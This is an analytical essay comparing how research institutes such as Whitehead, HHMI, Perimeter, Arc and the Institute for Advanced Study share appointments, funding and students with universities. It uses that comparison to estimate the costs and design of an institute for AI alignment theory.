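The Whitehead Institute and MIT's biology department jointly choose the institute's senior scientists, called Members, and the institute alone pays for their salaries and research (Whitehead Institute, 2025). Doctoral students who work there earn their degrees through the same department (MIT, *Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research*). The institute licenses its own patents. Fink (1996), its director at the time, reported more than 50 licensing agreements in *The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research*.

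HHMI signs an agreement with a university before it appoints anyone there. The scientist stays in the same building and remains a professor, but HHMI becomes the employer and pays the salary and benefits. It also pays the university an occupancy fee for the laboratory. Investigators, as HHMI calls most of these scientists, must spend at least 75 percent of their working time on research, which leaves at most a quarter for teaching, committees and everything else. With HHMI's approval, they may also hold a leadership role at another nonprofit.

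According to Tenn's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced*, each of 33 new investigators was to receive about $9 million over seven years, or $1.3 million a year. An investigator who fails HHMI's scientific review keeps full salary and a research budget for two more years, and the university keeps receiving its occupancy fee. Investigators who change universities can keep their HHMI post if HHMI approves. HHMI's *Laboratory Head Transfers* requires the new university to sign an agreement and give them a tenure-track position.

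The scientist assigns an invention to HHMI, which passes it on to the university and keeps a permanent licence to use it for research. Under HHMI's *Intellectual Property Protection and Licensing at Host Institutions*, the university handles patents and licences, and the two institutions share the income. Assigning inventions in this order prevents the scientist from promising the same one to two employers. HHMI also objects to any licence that would require its laboratories to disclose future results to a company before publication.

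The Perimeter Institute is unusual because it advertises its own tenured posts as well as associate posts, which it can share with a university. It had 28 research faculty, 19 associate faculty and more than 150 postdocs and graduate students (Perimeter Institute, 2025). Its doctoral students work at the institute but get their degrees from a partner university. The supervisor must have a full or adjunct appointment at that university, according to Zhou's *Job Opportunities*. An adjunct appointment is a secondary, often unpaid post, so a physicist can supervise students without becoming a full member of a department.

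The Arc Institute employs its core investigators for renewable eight-year terms and gives them unrestricted funding. They can also hold posts at a partner university. Of three core investigators it announced in one round, two were recruited through searches it coordinated with Stanford's pathology and genetics departments. Another search was open only to existing faculty of a partner university. According to Arc Institute's *Arc’s Scientific Community*, each investigator gets a guaranteed budget for a laboratory of up to 18 people, and graduate students from all three partner universities can do their doctoral research there.

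The philanthropists Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930. It gives its professors permanent posts without teaching duties and invites visiting scholars, many of them only a few years past their doctorates. It is legally separate from Princeton University, although its mathematicians worked in the university's mathematics building for most of the 1930s. The physicist Richard Feynman, a doctoral student at Princeton soon afterwards, wrote in his memoir that the institute's professors suffered from having no students. He argued that teaching gives researchers something useful to do when they have no new ideas, and that students' questions often suggest new ones.

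| | Whitehead and MIT | HHMI and its hosts | Perimeter and Waterloo | Arc and its partners | Institute for Advanced Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Whitehead | HHMI | Perimeter, or Waterloo for some joint posts | Arc | The institute |
| Who grants tenure | MIT, and Whitehead according to a 1982 report | Host university | Perimeter for its own faculty, Waterloo for joint posts there | Partner university, if the scientist has a post there | The institute |
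| Who admits and pays students | MIT admits them, Whitehead funds the laboratories | Host admits them, HHMI funds the laboratory | Waterloo and other universities admit them, pay unclear | Partner university admits them, Arc funds the laboratory | No students |
| Owner of inventions | Whitehead, which licenses them | Host, with a research licence for HHMI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Payment to the university | $7.5 million endowment in the 1981 offer | Occupancy fees and a share of royalties | Unclear | Unclear | No standing payment |
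| How a side can withdraw | Each can end its own half of a scientist's post, other terms unclear | HHMI can end an appointment after a two-year phase-out | Unclear | Arc can decline to renew after eight years | No partnership to leave |

Universities kept control of admissions and degrees in all four partnerships. They were much more flexible about who paid the professors.

### Jack Whitehead's search for a university

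Edwin "Jack" Whitehead, who made his fortune from a machine that analysed blood samples, began looking for a university to host a research institute in the early 1970s. Bender (2007) recounts in *Pushing life* that he announced a deal with Duke University, but it collapsed when he could not recruit a research director and people at Duke grew uneasy about his terms. A friend who later became the institute's secretary thought Whitehead should have found the director first and then chosen the university with the director's help.

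He did so on his second attempt. He recruited David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate and biologist then at MIT, and in October 1980 they were considering several universities.

In a letter to Whitehead, Stanford University (1980) proposed to lease him land for 51 years at no charge, after which the land and buildings would revert to the university. In exchange, the institute would build space for Stanford's own use, worth about $10 million of a $35 million project. Stanford also wanted about a quarter of the board seats and joint approval of the director. It would require only a limited group of senior scientists to qualify for faculty posts. It could make others professors "by courtesy", a title that would let them supervise graduate students without formal teaching duties.

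Stanford also expected the institute to follow its research policies, including those on openness, even though the institute would not be part of the university. A biology institute could accept this easily, but an alignment nonprofit with a secrecy policy like MIRI's probably could not.

Harvard wanted more say over appointments. After dinner with the dean of its medical school, Whitehead (1980) wrote that Harvard would run its normal searches for nearly all senior staff, giving it "virtual power of selection". He worried that this would limit the institute's flexibility, but accepted it as quality control because Baltimore did not mind.

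MIT had asked for less earlier the same day. Its president and provost told Whitehead that they had no objection to an independent board and would like one or two seats on it. Most of the meeting was about where to put the building, and Whitehead (1980) noted in his memo that the administrators grew more tense the closer the proposed site was to the centre of campus. He offered to house MIT biologists in about a quarter of the building in return for land.

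### The dispute at MIT

By September 1981 Whitehead was offering a $127 million package, roughly $450 million in today's money. According to The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility*, he would spend $20 million on a building and $5 million a year on running the institute, and later replace the annual payments with a $100 million endowment. MIT would get only a $7.5 million endowment for "unforeseen costs". The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (1)* (1981) reported that MIT was said to have preferred to take the money and use it independently.

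Professors objected mainly because people employed by someone else would become full members of the MIT faculty. Critics asked whether the institute's scientists might get special treatment in tenure decisions or feel more loyal to the institute than to MIT. Some also suspected Whitehead of trying to make money from MIT's research. John Pratt, a former associate director of the institute, told Bender that the concern about outside employment was "entirely legitimate" but that the accusation of profiteering made no sense, because the institute was a nonprofit with no shareholders.

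The joint appointment process answered the most serious objection. Whitehead chose whom to employ but needed the biology department's agreement to make anyone an MIT professor, so in effect each side had a veto over the people they would share. The $7.5 million helped cover MIT's extra costs, while Whitehead's board controlled the institute's budget. No contract could settle the question of loyalty, which depended on whether the scientists kept teaching and taking part in the department.

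Provost Francis Low conceded that the plan had "some difficulties" but thought the benefits clearly outweighed them. According to Bender, the faculty eventually voted overwhelmingly in favour. *Council Debates MIT Research Facility*, a 1982 newspaper report, says that MIT's governing board approved the institute in December 1981 despite dissent from some faculty. Baltimore later called it "a nasty year". Bender wrote for the institute's 25th anniversary and quotes its supporters, so he may understate the opposition.

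### What happened afterwards

The professors who feared divided loyalty seem to have been mostly wrong. In 1996 the institute's 13 Members took a full part in the biology department, and 56 MIT graduate students worked at the institute. The Members' loyalty is hard to measure, and Fink was describing his own institute, but the partnership has lasted more than 40 years, and it probably would not have if it had left the department short of teachers.

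Whitehead also gave its scientists secure careers. It opened with five founding Members: Baltimore, Harvey Lodish and Robert Weinberg from MIT, Gerald Fink from Cornell and Rudolf Jaenisch from Hamburg. All except Baltimore were still listed as Members in December 2025. The institute had only 19 Members by then, which suggests that it chose not to spend its money on expanding quickly.

The institute did well on citations almost at once. Whitehead Institute's *2007 annual report* (2007) cites rankings by the newsletter Science Watch that placed the institute first in the world in genetics and molecular biology in 1990 and fourth for high-impact papers from 2002 to 2006. Those rankings partly reflect whom it hired, including Baltimore, who had won his Nobel Prize in 1975, years before the institute existed.

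Eric Lander's career is a better sign that the Whitehead Institute added something. Lander was a mathematician at Harvard Business School who wanted to apply mathematics and computing to genetics. Whitehead gave him a fellowship that let him run his own research group without first doing an ordinary postdoc. He went on to direct the largest federally funded centre for mapping and sequencing genomes, and became a biology professor at MIT. A biology department would have been much less likely to give a laboratory to someone with his background.

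Whitehead also lost its largest project because of that success. In 2003 Whitehead, Harvard, Harvard's hospitals and MIT announced the Broad Institute, a $300 million venture that Harvard Magazine described in *Genomic Joint Venture*. Whitehead's genome centre became the core of the new institute.

Shared appointments can also be awkward to end. David Sabatini left the Whitehead Institute and HHMI in 2021 after an investigation into sexual harassment. Williams reports in *Cell Biologist David Sabatini Fired for Sexual Harassment* that he resigned his MIT professorship only in April 2022, after the university recommended revoking his tenure. Sabatini denied wrongdoing and sued the institute, its director and a former colleague. Tenure protected his MIT professorship for several months after his Whitehead job ended. A university that grants tenure to another organisation's staff may therefore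 have to deal with them on its own when that organisation lets them go.

In *Establishing a successful biomedical research institute*, Kong (2002), then an MIT business student, attributes Whitehead's success to good scientists, the endowment, the tie to a top university, sound decisions, the location and a family-like culture. Kong argues that each made the others more effective. This is plausible, but a study of one successful institute cannot show which of these factors a new institute could do without.

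### Whether institutes outperform departments

In the best-known relevant study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 biologists who had won early-career prizes and mostly depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared what each group published afterwards. In the final version, from 2011, they estimated that HHMI's support increased scientists' output of papers by 39 percent and their output of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent.

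HHMI's scientists also failed more often. They published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they took more risks. According to MIT News, Azoulay explains that scientists try new directions only if they have time to experiment and believe that nobody will punish them for failing in the short term.

The effect is so large that some readers doubt it. The blog Nintil says it may be too good to be true and points out that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Azoulay himself has said it is unclear how far the approach could expand.

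The main weakness of this evidence is that HHMI picks people it expects to do well. Suppose that some biologists will go on to write ten top papers each and the rest only one, whoever funds them. If half of the people HHMI picks are ten-paper biologists, its scientists will average 5.5 top papers. If only a fifth of the comparison group are, that group will average 2.8. HHMI's scientists would then write 96 percent more top papers even if its money made no difference. Matching people on past papers removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from interviews, reputation or a promising unpublished idea.

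The study also provides little evidence about where scientists should work, because HHMI's investigators and the comparison group were mostly in the same kinds of university department. The two groups differed in who funded them, how much money they had and how long they could rely on it. For alignment researchers, the study is therefore better evidence for long, flexible funding than for leaving a university.

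NIH allows a more direct comparison of locations because it runs its own laboratories and also funds scientists elsewhere. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* covers 1,594 grants to NIH's own scientists and 97,054 to outside institutions, mostly universities, from 2009 to 2019. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the internal grants had more influence on later clinical research. Universities may look cheaper than they are, since they often pay part of a professor's salary and may absorb other costs that NIH covers in its own laboratories. The two groups also do different work, and scientists choose which to join.

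The evidence is similar in Germany, which has long funded independent research institutes alongside its universities. Dusdal et al. (2020) counted articles in science, technology, mathematics and health journals from 1950 to 2010 and found that the institutes' contribution had grown. But according to *Germany's Science Production Engines*, a summary published by Ideas on Europe, universities still produced two-thirds of the articles, with less research funding per person and with students to teach. Counting articles gives a minor paper as much weight as a breakthrough, and a large sector will naturally publish more than a small one.

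A stronger study would follow the same scientists before and after they moved between a department and an institute. That would control for constant differences in ability, although scientists may move just when their work is starting to go well. Of these studies, only the German one includes mathematics, and article counts are a poor way to judge a field where important results are rare. The evidence therefore doesn't show that independent institutes produce better science than departments. It moderately supports long funding terms with room for failure, which a university could also provide if a donor paid for them.

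### What an institute for alignment theory would cost

Biology institutes need very large endowments. Whitehead's was worth $715.8 million in 2024, or about $38 million per Member, according to Wikipedia's *Whitehead Institute*. Spending 4 percent of this a year, a common rate for endowments, would provide about $1.5 million per Member. Arc had a budget of $82.8 million in 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Arc Institute*.

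Theorists are much cheaper. Suppose a senior theorist costs $250,000 a year with benefits, two postdocs cost $100,000 each, two doctoral students cost $60,000 each, and travel and visitors cost $30,000. That comes to $600,000 a year, less than half of what HHMI spends on an investigator. Ten such groups would cost $6 million a year, which an endowment of $150 million could pay for indefinitely at 4 percent. This is slightly less than the single grant Coefficient Giving made to Resolution in 2026.

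An endowment is only one way to spend the money. The table shows how many of these groups $150 million could support for different lengths of time. The last two rows exclude interest.

| How long the money lasts | Senior theorists, each with a small group |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely, at 4% a year | 10 |
| 8 years, the length of an Arc term | 31 |
| 3 years | 83 |

These estimates leave out computing. Theorists who use AI models for much of their mathematics could easily spend more on computing than on salaries, and a fixed endowment would be a poor match for a cost that changes quickly.

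Theorists also have no laboratories to share, which makes an institute cheaper but weakens its bargaining position. Both Stanford and MIT had reason to want Whitehead's building, and he offered MIT a quarter of it. An alignment institute with twenty offices has nothing comparable to offer, but it could pay for professors who supervise the university's students, or share its computing power. Occupancy fees like HHMI's would also be a sensible way to avoid the usual dispute over overhead, because theorists would pay only for the rooms they used.

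### Where the theorists would come from

The main limit is probably the number of senior theorists, rather than money. The field may have only a few dozen, so filling 83 posts, or even 31, would mean hiring nearly all of them away from their present jobs or lowering the standard. The first row of the table is more realistic, and an institute can start with five people, as Whitehead did.

A joint appointment makes this shortage less harmful. When Baltimore, Lodish and Weinberg joined Whitehead, they remained in MIT's biology department and could keep supervising its students. The department also gained Fink and Jaenisch. When Murfet left Melbourne, its students lost a full-time supervisor. If Timaeus could have offered him an arrangement like Whitehead's, he could have worked there nearly full time while remaining a professor at Melbourne.

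But Whitehead had a large advantage because MIT already had a biology department that wanted the same kind of scientist. No university has a department of alignment theory. A candidate would have to impress mathematicians, statisticians, philosophers or computer scientists, and unusual researchers can fit badly into a conventional faculty, as FHI's did at Oxford. If such a faculty had a veto like the MIT department's, it could end up filling the institute with the candidates it favours, and someone who published mostly on forums would have little chance of being appointed.

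The courtesy professorships that Stanford offered, and the adjunct posts that Perimeter's physicists can use, would suit alignment better. They let a researcher supervise doctoral students without getting tenure from the university. The university takes less risk, so it is more likely to agree, and the institute can hire people the department would never tenure. The researcher gets no job security from the university, so the institute has to provide it through an endowment or long contracts.

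The Institute for Advanced Study would be the worst model for alignment research at present. It can do without students because hundreds of university departments produce young mathematicians and physicists for it to invite. Alignment theory has hardly any such departments, so an institute that hired the leading theorists and gave them no students would leave few people to train new ones. This would matter less if AI models soon did most of the research.

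The main attraction of the HHMI model for such a small field is that nobody has to move. Ten theorists at ten universities could each keep tenure and train students, and funding each of them at $600,000 a year for seven years would cost $42 million in total. But they would see less of each other than colleagues in one building, and they would miss the kind of contact available at Perimeter, whose visitor programme attracts more than 1,800 people a year. Regular long visits to one place would recover some of that contact fairly cheaply.

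### Years instead of decades

Whitehead spent about ten years looking for a university. Even after he had found David Baltimore, it took 14 months to get from the first MIT meeting to the governing board's approval. The building was finished in July 1984, almost four years after that meeting. A researcher who expects superintelligence within three years would see little point in starting such a negotiation.

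A theory institute could avoid construction by renting offices, but it would still have to negotiate over who becomes a professor. HHMI's approach should be faster once a university has signed its first agreement, because later appointments can use the same terms. An alignment donor would also have to negotiate a first agreement, but it could save time by starting from HHMI's published policies, which many universities already know, and by approaching universities that host HHMI investigators.

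The length of the terms is a smaller problem. A seven- or eight-year appointment is longer than many alignment researchers think they have to do their work, but short for a mathematician who wants a career. If the theorist also keeps tenure at a university, the donor can let the appointment lapse if the field changes, and the theorist will still have a job. HHMI's two-year phase-out also gives students and postdocs time to finish or find other support.

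The quickest option would be to fund alignment posts at an institute that already has agreements with a university. At a 4 percent payout, an endowment of $6.25 million would cover a $250,000 salary. The Perimeter Institute and the University of Waterloo's applied mathematics department have already advertised a similar post. They sought an assistant professor working on AI, theoretical physics and mathematical foundations, who would have a tenure-track position at Waterloo and associate faculty status at Perimeter. Someone who studied how neural networks learn might qualify, although the advertisement does not call for work on alignment.

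Alignment researchers do not seem to have published a detailed proposal to copy any of these agreements. A better-known idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the international particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Most versions would pool governments' money and computing power to build advanced AI, which is a very different aim from letting a few dozen theorists work for a nonprofit while remaining professors.
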